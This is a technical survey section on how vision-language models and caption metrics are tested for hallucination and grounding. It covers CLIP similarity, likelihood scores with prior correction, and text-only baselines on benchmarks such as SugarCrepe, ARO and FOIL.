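Similarity scores do much better when the altered caption simply swaps one noun for another. CLIP's 87.2% on FOIL was an early example. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) reports 89.0% for the smaller CLIP model and 92.5% for the larger one on the FOIL items in VALSE, a broader collection of altered captions.

Gomes and colleagues also compare metrics on nocaps-FOIL. The table shows how often each metric scored the original caption above its altered copy, and its AUROC, which compares captions across different images.

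| Metric | Two-way accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, ViT-B | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| CLIPScore, ViT-L | 90.7% | 75.1% |
| PAC-S++, ViT-L | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| LongCLIP, ViT-L | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| BEiTScore, large version | 98.2% | 88.8% |
| EXPERT | 98.5% | 92.2% |

The first four metrics use similarities between separate image and text vectors. Sarto and colleagues' PAC-S++ calculates its score the same way as CLIPScore, but its CLIP model had additional training with generated images and captions as extra matching pairs. BEiTScore processes the image and caption together in one network, and EXPERT is a much larger VLM trained to rate captions.

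The best metrics now have such high two-way accuracy that it barely separates them, but AUROC still shows a clear difference. LongCLIP and BEiTScore differ by 1.4 points in accuracy and by 8.8 points in AUROC. Given an accurate and an altered caption for the same photograph, both usually score the accurate one higher, but BEiTScore's values are more comparable between photographs.

BEiTScore's advantage comes partly from training on the same kind of task. Its training data includes altered captions, some from FOIL's training set. When Gomes and colleagues left out the training stage that used such captions, the AUROC of the large version fell from 88.8% to 75.5%, about the same as CLIP's.

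Unfamiliar objects are a weak explanation for CLIP's low score on the nocaps part of OHD-Caps, where most models do worst. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores there to objects outside the usual categories, but on nocaps-FOIL, the smaller CLIP model gets 89.5% when the objects are outside COCO's categories and 84.1% when they are inside. Liu and colleagues also note that these objects are new relative to the data for their own later training, not to CLIP's original training on web images. Some other feature of the images or captions may be responsible for CLIP's low score.

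### Errors beyond the text limit

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). To test metrics on longer text, Gomes and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert errors into detailed descriptions. Every error comes after the 77th token, except in a separate set about text visible in the image.

On these long descriptions, both CLIP models had an AUROC of 50% but an accuracy of 0%, even though guessing should get half of the pairs right. CLIP receives exactly the same words from both versions, so it gives them the same score. A tie counts as a failure because the reference caption must score higher, so the 0% doesn't mean that CLIP scores the false descriptions higher. The AUROC is 50% because the two sets of scores are indistinguishable.

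The larger version of LongCLIP, which can process the whole text, ranks 69.2% of the pairs correctly, and the large version of BEiTScore ranks 90.7% correctly. Their AUROCs are only 54.0% and 68.5%. A single error in a long description changes the score slightly, while the score varies much more across different images and their descriptions. A metric that usually ranks the two versions correctly may therefore still be of little use for finding faulty descriptions in a large collection.

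### Ranking images instead of captions

CLIP's scores can also show whether an error makes a description match its image less closely. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) compared each description with 5,000 COCO photographs and recorded the rank of the correct photograph, where 1 is best.

One experiment used 37 detailed descriptions that combined information from several human captions. These were checked by hand to make sure they contained no hallucinations, and GPT-4o-mini then produced three false versions of each by changing one detail. With the false versions, the right photograph's mean rank worsened from 17.05 to 30.91, a statistically significant change (p = 0.017).

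On average, then, CLIP's scores changed in the right direction when a description contained an error. But a mean rank of about 31 out of 5,000 is within the top 1%, so the false descriptions generally matched the right photograph better than almost all of the others. A few large changes in rank could also account for much of the difference, and the mean doesn't show how many of the false versions scored lower than the original.

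Kapur and colleagues designed the measure to test how specific a description is, and they warn that it can't replace hallucination detection. A false detail may happen to distinguish the right photograph from the others, and the rank could then stay good or even improve.

### Why CLIP passes some tests and fails others

The same scores can pass a replacement test and fail the half-truth test. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a ball, and a model gives these invented scores:

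| Description | True? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | Yes | 0.24 |
| A dog and a ball | Yes | 0.27 |
| A dog and a frisbee | No | 0.25 |

A replacement test compares the description that adds the ball, which is in the picture, with the one that adds the frisbee, which is not. The model passes because it scores the first 0.27 and the second 0.25. It fails the half-truth test, which compares the frisbee description with the one that adds nothing, because the description without an addition scores only 0.24. Adding either object raised the score, but adding the ball raised it more.

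FOIL and nocaps-FOIL replace a true detail with a false one, as does the experiment by Kapur and colleagues in most cases. The loss of the true detail may therefore be enough to lower the score, while in the half-truth test the model has to penalize the false detail itself.

This explanation is incomplete, because CLIP does well on some tests that only add content. SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, includes full captions with a false object added. Gomes and colleagues found that the smaller CLIP model preferred the accurate caption in 87.3% of these pairs, compared with 40.2% for false entities in the first COCO set of half-truths.

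One possible reason is the length of the starting text. "A dog" leaves most of a photograph undescribed, so almost any suitable addition could bring the text closer to the image. A full caption already covers the main content, so an extra object adds less. The false objects also come from different procedures, and some may be easier to reject from the wording alone. Neither Kargi and colleagues nor Gomes and colleagues varied the length of the starting text while keeping the false addition the same, so the cause remains uncertain.

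The OHD-Caps result is easier to reconcile with SugarCrepe. If CLIP won each comparison with an inserted object 87.3% of the time, and the comparisons were independent, it would win all 21 about 6% of the time (0.873²¹). The smaller CLIP model ranks the reference first in 14.3% of the items, even though each item also includes six deletions. This higher figure is possible because the comparisons are not independent. A low score on OHD-Caps is therefore compatible with fairly high two-way accuracy, and only the half-truth test shows CLIP doing worse than chance.

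### Scoring each noun separately

A wrong ranking could mean that CLIP's image vector lacks the information needed to detect an absent object, or that the information is there but the score for a whole sentence doesn't reflect it. To test the second possibility, Oh and Hwang changed how they calculated the score, without further training.

Their method, F-CLIPScore, uses a program to find the nouns in a caption. It then averages the score of the full sentence with the score of every noun on its own:

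F-CLIPScore = (sentence score + sum of noun scores) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of nouns. If a caption adds a chair to a street scene, the word "chair" gets its own comparison with the image. A low score for that word brings down the average, even if the full sentence scores well.

On OHD-Caps, this raised the accuracy of the larger CLIP model from 22.6% to 62.2% on both COCO and Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on nocaps. The image vectors were the same, so they must have contained more information about the objects than the ordinary score showed. Liu and colleagues had treated the low scores as evidence of a weakness in CLIP's visual component, but Oh and Hwang conclude that the component's limited capacity may not be the main cause of object hallucination.

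If single nouns tend to score lower than full sentences, each extra noun will lower the average, whether or not the object is in the picture. This would help on OHD-Caps, where 21 of the 27 altered captions add objects. It can't explain the whole improvement, because the reference caption also has to beat captions with an object deleted, which the same tendency would favour. But OHD-Caps contains no captions with true additions, so it can't be used to measure how much of the gain comes from recognizing absent objects. The three-way comparison of Kargi and colleagues could be, because a method that penalized every extra noun would also lower the score of the true addition.

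## Tests that score by the probability of the text

A VLM that generates text can score a caption by the probability that it would write exactly those words when shown the image. This likelihood score depends on the image, but also on the caption's length, its spelling, and how common its wording is. A good ranking result is evidence of grounding only if these other influences don't explain it.

### Scoring a finished caption

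For an image i and a caption t made up of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the likelihood score is the product of each token's probability, given the image and the tokens before it:

P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) × P(t₂ | t₁, i) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, i)

Suppose a model gives "brown" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a photograph's caption, and "grass" a probability of 0.3 as the next word. The caption "brown grass" then scores 0.006, the product of the two.

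A model writes a caption one token at a time because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. A finished caption already has all its tokens, so the model can compute every probability in a single pass. With many images, scoring is still slower than with CLIP, which can compute a caption's vector once and reuse it. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* that a captioning model has to score every text again for each new image.

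The product quickly becomes tiny, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithms are negative, so a total closer to zero means a more probable caption.

### Captions of different lengths

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so adding words to the end of a caption can't raise its probability. Dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens removes this penalty but can favor longer captions instead. This table uses invented scores for a photograph of a dog running on a beach, with no ball, and treats each word as one token.

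| Caption | Words | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog runs on a beach (reference) | 6 | −12.0 | −2.00 |
| A dog runs on a beach with a ball (false insertion) | 9 | −16.5 | −1.83 |
| A dog runs (deletion, still true) | 3 | −7.5 | −2.50 |

The sum ranks the reference above the insertion but below the deletion, and the average does the reverse. The insertion has a higher average than the reference because "with a ball" is easy to predict, at −1.5 per word. The sum ranks the insertion correctly, but it would also have ranked the longer caption lower if the photograph had contained a ball.

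Published tests use both methods. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) average the logarithms in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* and call the result VisualGPTScore. Tschannen and colleagues appear to sum the logarithms, since their printed scores run from about −17 to −149, far too low for averages per token.

This matters for SugarCrepe, which has three kinds of altered caption. "Replace" changes a detail, "Swap" exchanges two details within the caption, and "Add" inserts a false one. Tschannen and colleagues trained two captioning models that get about 99% of the Add items right, and consider the category essentially solved. But a summed score tends to penalize any addition, true or false, and SugarCrepe has no true additions to compare. With the averaged score, Lin and colleagues' main model, BLIP, gets 91% of the Add items right. The models also differ in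 other ways, so length may explain only part of the gap.

Spelling also affects likelihood. One accurate caption in SugarCrepe reads "There is a stuffed animal sitting on the toliet", and the altered caption has "decorated toilet". The accurate caption scored −62.1 and the false one −49.8, so the model failed the item. With the spelling corrected, the accurate caption scored −36.8, and the model would have passed. The misspelling lowered the score by 25 points, about twice as much as the false detail did.

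Punctuation may have a similar effect. In another pair, the reference caption ends in "Gladys and Detroit" without a full stop, the altered caption ends in "Gladys and Chicago." with one, and the reference scores 25 points higher. When a bird's yellow "head" becomes a yellow "beak" and both captions end in a full stop, the difference is only 4 points. Most of the printed examples follow this pattern, but Tschannen and colleagues chose them by hand and did not test punctuation separately.

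### Correcting for the language prior

The language prior can make a false caption win simply because its wording is common. Lin and colleagues derive a correction from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a caption given an image to the probability of the image given the caption:

P(t | i) = P(i | t) × P(t) / P(i)

P(t) is the language prior, and P(i) is the same for every caption of one image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Lin and colleagues assume that P(i | t) is the same in the training data and the test. A white duck looks the same in both, in other words, but captions about white ducks may be more common in one than in the other. The best score for the test is then proportional to

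P_train(t | i) × P_test(t) / P_train(t).

If captions are as common in the test as in the training data, the last two terms cancel and the ordinary likelihood is the best score. If every caption in the test is equally common, P_test(t) is a constant, and the best score is the likelihood divided by the prior. To cover the cases in between, Lin and colleagues raise the prior to a power α between 0 and 1:

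corrected score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

Setting α to 0 leaves the likelihood unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction.

The prior has to be estimated because the VLM always requires an image as input. One method averages the caption's likelihood over many training images. Another uses images of random noise, which contain nothing to describe, and takes less compute. On Winoground, a small test of word order and meaning, three noise images worked slightly better than 1,000 training images.

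However, noise images are not always a good substitute for real photographs. When BLIP had to pick the right caption from thousands for each Flickr30K photograph, the uncorrected likelihood ranked the right caption first 34.6% of the time. Full correction with noise images lowered this to 27.8%, while full correction with the test photographs raised it to 58.7%. A caption's probability given noise can therefore differ a lot from its average probability given real photographs.

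The fully corrected score is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The PMI of a caption and an image is

log [P(t, i) / (P(t) × P(i))] = log [P(t | i) / P(t)].

PMI is positive when the image makes the caption more probable than usual. It tends to overrate rare text, which is one reason to choose an α below 1. For a single image, any α above 0 gives the same ranking as the variant PMIᵏ with k = 1/α.

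The likelihood is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum with one term per token. These terms help locate the words that the image supports. *VEGAS* (2026), a metric for video captions, uses this kind of split to relate each token to the parts of the picture that a viewer did or did not look at.

### People posing or cooking in a kitchen

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. The false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" describes a more common scene than the true one, "people are posing in a kitchen". The table adds a second photograph, in which the people are cooking. All the numbers are invented, and real captions have much lower probabilities. The prior is 0.001 for "posing" and 0.006 for "cooking".

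| Photograph | Caption | Likelihood (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People posing | posing (true) | 0.010 | 0.32 | 10 |
| People posing | cooking (false) | 0.012 | 0.15 | 2 |
| People cooking | posing (false) | 0.006 | 0.19 | 6 |
| People cooking | cooking (true) | 0.030 | 0.39 | 5 |

For the first photograph, the uncorrected likelihood is higher for the false caption (0.012) than for the accurate one (0.010). But the image makes "posing" ten times as probable as usual and "cooking" only twice as probable, so the full correction reverses the ranking, as does any α above about 0.10.

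For the second photograph, the uncorrected likelihood ranks the captions correctly, but the full correction does not. Any picture of people in a kitchen makes both captions much more probable than usual, and the "posing" caption gains proportionally more because its prior is lower. An α of 0.5 ranks the captions correctly for both photographs.

The preference for "cooking" can also be measured without an image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) defines a linguistic-prior score as a text-only model's probability for its preferred answer divided by the sum of its probabilities for that answer and the correct one. If the model gave "cooking" six times the probability of "posing", the score would be 6/7, or 0.86. A score of 0.5 means that the text doesn't favour the wrong answer.

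A prior can be useful as well as misleading. If the photograph is too blurred to show what the people are doing, "cooking" is a reasonable guess. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce hallucination without retraining, warns that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous. A test of grounding, though, should not reward a correct guess that comes from the prior.

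### Choosing the strength of the correction

The best α depends on how the altered captions were made. Some tests shuffle the words of the reference caption, producing text such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". Such text has a very low prior, so the prior helps to identify the accurate caption. On one shuffled set with five captions per image, BLIP's accuracy is 99.5% with no correction and 44.5% with full correction. The 99.5% is weak evidence of grounding, because word order alone is enough to identify the accurate caption.

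An α near 1 works better when all the captions are plausible. Winoground pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a person on top of the world" and "the world on top of a person". The model gets a point only if it picks the right caption for both images, so always choosing the more common caption scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. BLIP's score rises from 27.5% without correction to 33.7% with full correction and 36.6% with a tuned α of about 0.86.

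Some correction can help even when the test captions come from the training data, where the theory recommends an α of 0. Lin and colleagues tested whether BLIP could pick the right caption from 100 in its own training set. It did so for 59% of images without correction and 94% with full correction. They suggest that the model exaggerates the prior, so that its estimate is the true P(t | i) multiplied by an extra factor of P(t)^β. Averaging this estimate over images gives P(t)^(1+β) instead of P(t). Setting α to β/(1 + β), which is 0.5 if β is 1, therefore cancels the extra factor.

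### Likelihood and similarity on SugarCrepe

BLIP can produce a similarity score, a likelihood score and the matching score that Liu and colleagues used on OHD-Caps, which allows a direct comparison of the three. The table shows the percentage of SugarCrepe pairs in which each score ranked the accurate caption higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| BLIP score | Replace | Swap | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
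| Similarity | 85.8 | 73.8 | 85.7 |
| Matching | 88.7 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Likelihood, uncorrected (α = 0) | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Likelihood, fully corrected (α = 1) | 83.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Likelihood, tuned α | 95.1 | 92.4 | 97.4 |

The uncorrected likelihood does better than similarity in every category, with the largest difference on Swap. One Swap item changes "A tennis player is taking a swing on a red court" to "A red player is taking a swing on a tennis court". The two captions contain the same words, so a score that is insensitive to word order can hardly tell them apart. The likelihood score depends on word order because the model predicts each word from the ones before it.

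However, "red player" is also an unusual phrase, and a model could give it a low probability without using the image. The fully corrected scores suggest that such cues account for part of the likelihood score's advantage over similarity. With the text prior divided out, the likelihood score is still 12 points better on Swap, but it is about equal on Add and slightly worse on Replace. These results don't isolate the contribution of the image either, since full correction can overrate rare captions. Still, the 93.3% on Replace is not a pure measure of grounding, because BLIP's text prior alone is higher for the accurate caption in about three quarters of those pairs.

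The tuned α gives the best result in all three categories, so a partial correction works better than no correction or a full one. The largest gain is on Add, from 91.0% to 97.4%. This may be because false additions made of predictable words raise the averaged score, and dividing by part of the prior removes some of that increase.

Likelihood sometimes does worse than similarity. When BLIP-2 generates text through the language model FLAN-T5, its uncorrected likelihood gets 76.2% on Add, compared with 86.5% for BLIP-2's similarity score. Tuning α raises the likelihood result to 91.8%, a much larger gain than it gives BLIP.

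Tschannen and colleagues compare the two approaches using models trained on the same web data, one to write captions and the other to match them to images as CLIP does. The captioning model is far better when the altered caption replaces a relation (85.2% against 67.1%), but the matching model is better when the caption replaces an object (94.1% against 91.1%). The overall advantage of likelihood on SugarCrepe therefore doesn't extend to naming the wrong object, which is the classic form of hallucination.

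### When hallucinated sentences are more likely

SugarCrepe's errors were injected into human captions by a language model. Likelihood does much worse on the natural errors in HalDec-Bench. The largest version of Llama 4 that Saito and colleagues tested, with 400 billion parameters, tended to assign higher likelihoods to hallucinated sentences even when given random images. The trend was similar with the right image.

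A random photograph gives a rough estimate of P(t). The result with the right image is more serious for a ranking test, because it means the information in that image was not enough to overcome this preference.

One reason to expect such a preference is that a captioning model usually writes words to which it assigns high probability, so its errors tend to be plausible. Another VLM that has learned similar patterns of language will often assign those errors high probability too. An error injected by someone else isn't selected this way.

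However, the experiment compares different sentences, which may vary in subject and wording as well as in truth, so it is not a paired ranking test. Saito and colleagues also found that the first sentence of a caption tends to have a higher likelihood, perhaps because it gives a general overview. They do not report likelihoods divided by the prior, so it is unknown whether Lin and colleagues' correction would give the correct sentences higher scores than the incorrect ones.

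### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at single words instead of whole sentences. They had six VLMs caption 5,000 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to mark the objects that were not there. They then tested whether a low probability for the first token of an object's name could identify these hallucinations. The average AUROC was 70.3%, ranging from 64.3% for InternVL2-8B to 81.1% for InstructBLIP.

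Here the hallucinated objects were less probable than the real ones. This seems to contradict the result for Llama 4, but the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues used the captioner's own probability for one word, while Saito and colleagues used one detector's probability for whole sentences, most of which came from other captioners. A sentence with one improbable object can still have a high likelihood if the rest of it is generic.

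Chen and colleagues tested which hallucinations came from language by giving each VLM its own caption again with a blank grey image. They counted a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the same false object at the same point, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed. Suppose a model has written "a plate of food and a fork" for a picture with no fork. If it still predicts "fork" after "a plate of food and a" when the image is blank, the error probably comes from the text. If it predicts "glass" instead, something in the photograph contributed to the error, though the text may have contributed too.

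Word probability detected the language-based hallucinations relatively poorly. Methods that use the model's internal representations or attention scored 12 to 24 points higher on AUPRC, a detection measure on which random guessing scores the share of objects that are hallucinated. On the image-sensitive errors, word probability and these methods performed about equally. These results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the other models showed similar trends. They fit the idea that the language prior makes some false words probable, so checking for low probability doesn't reliably reveal them.

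A second experiment tested whether the detection methods used the image. Chen and colleagues kept the original captions and labels but computed the detection scores with the blank image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, detection by word probability fell to chance or below, so its earlier success had depended on the photograph. Two methods based on attention kept most of their performance, because their scores largely reflected how late a word came in the caption, and late words are more often hallucinated.

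A word can depend on the image and still be false, as when a blurred shape leads a model to write "dog" when the animal is a cat. A blank-image test can show that the picture influenced the text, but a separate check is needed to show that the text is correct.

### Ranking a model's own possible errors

Likelihood can also help choose difficult errors for a test. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) collects wrong answers to questions about images by sampling many answers from a VLM and listing other possible values for the detail asked about. It scores each wrong answer by its average log-probability per token and keeps the highest-scoring ones. FOIL also kept the altered captions to which a captioning model assigned the highest probability, but *DreamRealm* takes its errors from the model it aims to improve.

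In one example, two zebras are grazing and a third is looking around. The wrong answer "One grazing; two observing or resting" gets a weight of 20.7%, and "Running rapidly across the field" gets 2.8%. Cui and colleagues warn that these weights are not the probabilities that the model will make each error, because they depend on which other answers are in the list. Averaging over tokens also understates the difference in probability between the answers. The weights differ by a factor of about seven, or a difference of 2 in average log probability per token. If both answers had ten tokens, the model would be e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely to write the first. Because the list contains only errors, the ranking can't show whether any of them would score higher than the correct answer.

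Cui and colleagues also edit the photograph so that a wrong answer becomes true, then compare the likelihood of the same answer for the original and edited images. This avoids the problem of the language prior, because the text is identical and P(t) cancels out:

[P(t | edited) / P(t)^α] / [P(t | original) / P(t)^α] = P(t | edited) / P(t | original)

Length, spelling and punctuation can't favour one image over the other either. If the answer becomes more probable when the edit makes it true, the increase must come from the image. That increase could still be due to a side effect of the editing, so Cui and colleagues try to change as little of the picture as possible.

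### Likelihoods and prompted ratings

A prompted rating asks the VLM directly whether a sentence describes the image, so a sentence can score well even if the model would be unlikely to write it. The ratings of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 reached an AUROC of about 81% on sentences by two of the weaker captioners, ShareGPT and LLaVA, even though its likelihoods tended to favor the inaccurate sentences. The model therefore had enough information to detect many of the errors. Its ratings were close to chance on sentences by Gemini 3 Pro, at 53%, so they are not reliable for every kind of text.

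A likelihood ranking is evidence of what the model tends to write. If a VLM judges that a caption wrongly mentions a fork, but gives that caption a higher likelihood than the accurate one, it can detect the error when asked but may still be inclined to make it. The judgment alone would not reveal that inclination. Even so, the model won't necessarily write the more likely of the two captions, since both may be much less probable than some third caption.

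Likelihoods also show where the scores of two captions diverge. "People are posing in a kitchen" and "people are cooking in a kitchen" have the same probabilities for the first two words, so any difference comes from the third word and those after it. The words "in a kitchen" contribute even though they appear in both captions, because they are easier to predict after "cooking" than after "posing". A rating gives only one number for the whole sentence, but it doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities.

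## How much can be solved without the image

One published test item pairs the accurate caption "The boy is playing in the park" with "The park is playing in the boy". Anyone can pick the right one without seeing the photograph. A text-only baseline measures how often this is possible by using a method that receives only the captions. If it scores well above chance, a VLM's high score on the same test doesn't necessarily show grounding, because the VLM could have used the same clues in the wording.

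The simplest baseline picks the shorter caption. Others pick the caption to which a language model assigns a higher probability, or the one that a classifier scores as more grammatical or plausible. A VLM can also serve as its own baseline if the tester replaces the image with random noise.

### ARO and CREPE

The boy and the park come from ARO, a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that also contains "the grass is eating the horse". Two of its four parts swap words within a caption, and the other two scramble the word order of COCO and Flickr30K captions. CREPE, another benchmark from the same period, uses rules to replace words, swap them or add a negation. Its altered captions include "Ground in a basket on the flowers" and "Right has word another word. There is a words."

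*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and a similar collection, VL-CheckList. One was Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a grammar checker. On nine of the ten tasks, the better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models tested. The exception was VL-CheckList's object task, where Vera got 82.5% and the best CLIP model got 87.9%.

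Ordinary language models do even better on some of these tasks. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for OPT, a language model given only the captions, and for CLIP, which was also given the image.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP | OPT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0% | 59.0% | 84.7% |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0% | 62.0% | 79.8% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20.0% | 46.0% | 97.9% |
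| ARO, word order (Flickr30K) | 20.0% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| CREPE, replaced words | 16.7% | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7% | 26.6% | 72.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7% | 28.8% | 5.0% |

The wording of CREPE's negation captions contains a clue to which are accurate, even though OPT scores only 5.0% on them. The altered captions contain an added "no" or "not", so a rule that avoided those words would find most of the accurate ones. OPT usually ranks the wrong captions higher. When one text-only method scores low, another may therefore still succeed.

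### Building SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues. They asked ChatGPT to turn COCO captions into altered versions that were fluent and made logical sense. Where a rule had produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". They then compared the altered captions with the images by hand and removed any that were still true, as can happen when "child" is changed to "girl".

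Finally, Hsieh and colleagues filtered the pairs using Vera and the grammar checker. For each pair, they calculated how much higher the accurate caption scored than the altered one in plausibility and in grammar. They placed the pairs on a grid with these two differences as its axes. Every cell has an opposite cell, in which the altered caption scores higher by the same amounts. They kept equal numbers of pairs from each cell and its opposite, discarding the surplus at random. For example, if the accurate caption scored higher by 0.3 in plausibility and 0.1 in grammar in 30 pairs, and the altered caption scored higher by those amounts in only 10, they would discard 20 of the 30.

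After this step, no rule that uses only the two scores can pick the accurate caption much more often than guessing would. Vera gets about 49% on the final 7,512 pairs and the grammar checker gets 50%. But the filter can only balance differences that these two models detect.

### Stronger text-only models

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks and tried to solve several of them without images. They used LLaMA2-13B, a general language model, and BlindCap, a captioning model that they trained on web data and tested on captions alone. They also fine-tuned some copies of BlindCap on COCO captions.

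The table shows their SugarCrepe results in percent. "Summed" and "averaged" refer to the log probabilities of a caption's tokens, and BlindCap's scores are averaged. The last row, which is not in their paper, weights each category by its number of items.

| Altered caption | Items | CLIP | LLaMA, summed | LLaMA, averaged | BlindCap | BlindCap with COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add object | 2,062 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
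| Add attribute | 692 | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Replace object | 1,652 | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| Replace attribute | 788 | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| Swap objects | 246 | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| Swap attributes | 666 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Mean of the categories | | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
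| Mean of the items | 7,512 | 76.5 | 71.3 | 44.9 | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Without access to the images, BlindCap beats CLIP by up to 9.5 points on the mean score across categories. Its lead is largest when the altered caption adds something. When the altered caption replaces an object, as in the classic form of hallucination, CLIP leads by 19 points, so the clues BlindCap uses can't account for all of CLIP's score there.

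The results for added objects show how length can reveal the answer. Summed scores penalize the longer, altered caption, so LLaMA ranks the accurate one higher 92.0% of the time. Averaged scores can favour longer text, and with them LLaMA ranks the altered caption higher in almost 84% of the pairs. Length bias explains much of both results, and neither requires information about whether the added object is in the picture.

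BlindCap also averages its scores, yet it gets 97.5% on these items, so length is not the only clue. Udandarao and colleagues attribute its success to plausibility bias, meaning that the accurate captions are more typical as text. The instructions to ChatGPT may have contributed. Hsieh and colleagues included an example that adds a squirrel beside an elephant, and for attributes they asked for something "plausible but uncommon". A model trained on captions could learn that such details are rare.

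The same problem affects FOIL. On the FOIL items in VALSE, a text-only BlindCap trained on COCO scores 90.9% and CLIP scores 88.8%. Hessel and colleagues found that ranking FOIL's captions by length was no better than guessing, so length is not the clue. LLaMA scores 85.3% even with averaged scores, which suggests that the replacement often makes the wording less natural. FOIL's filtering with a 2015 captioning model evidently did not prevent this. CLIP's high accuracy on FOIL is therefore weak evidence of grounding.

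Some kinds of items don't have this problem. On VALSE's items about small numbers, all the text-only models score between 48% and 51%, while CLIP gets 62.5%.

### Why GPT-2 scores below chance

A more recent result suggests that SugarCrepe can't be solved without the image. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) tested GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, on captions alone. The model scored 97.4% and 98.4% on ARO's two word-order tasks but only 44.4% on SugarCrepe. The paper concludes that SugarCrepe is the only one of its caption-ranking benchmarks that can provide any evidence about grounding.

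Much of the disagreement with the earlier audit comes from how the two studies calculate their scores. Vo and colleagues average GPT-2's log probabilities over tokens and weight every SugarCrepe item equally. Udandarao and colleagues weight every category equally, so the 246 items with swapped objects count as much as the 2,062 with added objects. Weighting every item equally lowers LLaMA's score with averaged log probabilities from 52.5% to 44.9%, almost the same as GPT-2's. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them raises LLaMA's score to 71.3%.

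The choice of text model explains the rest. BlindCap averages over tokens as GPT-2 does, but it was trained on captions and scores 79.6%. Training on COCO captions raises the score to 84.2%. SugarCrepe's accurate captions come from COCO, so this training can teach the model their style and which objects they usually mention together. If the training data overlapped with the test set, the model could also have learned some of the exact captions.

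GPT-2's 44.4% is thus a poor guide to how many clues remain. Items with added objects make up 27% of SugarCrepe and lower averaged scores. Without the two Add categories, LLaMA's averaged score is about 56%, which is above chance.

In another control, Vo and colleagues used the text encoders of six dual-encoder models to compare both captions with human captions of a different, randomly chosen image. The more similar caption was the accurate one 63.1% of the time on average. Those human captions don't describe the image in question, so the wording of the accurate captions must be more like that of human captions in general.

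### Checking whether a model used the clues

A text-only baseline shows how well a model could score without the image, but not whether the model used that shortcut. On ARO's word-order tasks, a language model can find nearly every accurate caption from the text alone. Yet the six dual encoders that Vo and colleagues tested averaged 31.1% on the COCO captions and 38.1% on the Flickr30K captions. They would have scored far higher if they had relied on word order as GPT-2 did, so they made little use of it.

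A direct check is to keep the model and captions the same and change the image. Lin and colleagues did this with BLIP's likelihood score, replacing the photographs with random noise.

| Task | BLIP with noise | BLIP with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| SugarCrepe, Replace | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| SugarCrepe, Swap | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| SugarCrepe, Add | 70.9% | 91.0% |

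On ARO, the photograph adds less than one point, so BLIP's 99.4% accuracy is almost no evidence of grounding. On SugarCrepe, it adds between 14 and 20 points. BLIP gets 24.1% of the Replace pairs wrong with noise in place of the photograph, and 6.7% wrong with the photograph. This difference of 17.4 points means that the photograph corrects at least 72% of the errors BLIP makes with noise. The same calculation gives at least 61% for Swap and 69% for Add. These figures are better evidence that BLIP uses the image than its accuracy alone is.

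Noise is an imperfect substitute for a photograph, as Lin and colleagues' retrieval results showed, because a model may process such an unusual input differently. A photograph from another item avoids that problem but may happen to fit one of the captions. Either way, it helps to compare results item by item. If a model ranks the accurate caption higher by the same margin with the wrong image, that ranking comes from the text.

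### Filtering and better sets of captions

Filtering with a particular text model mainly protects a test against that model. When Udandarao and colleagues ran SugarCrepe's grammar filter on the finished test, it scored 52.7%. Two models from the same family that had been trained for other tasks scored 67.8% and 68.5%. The language model Flan-T5-XL scored 79.5% overall and 97.2% on added objects alone. Lin and colleagues had found only 40.9% for Flan-T5 on the Add items using averaged scores, so the scoring method can change whether the same captions appear solvable without the image, even with one model.

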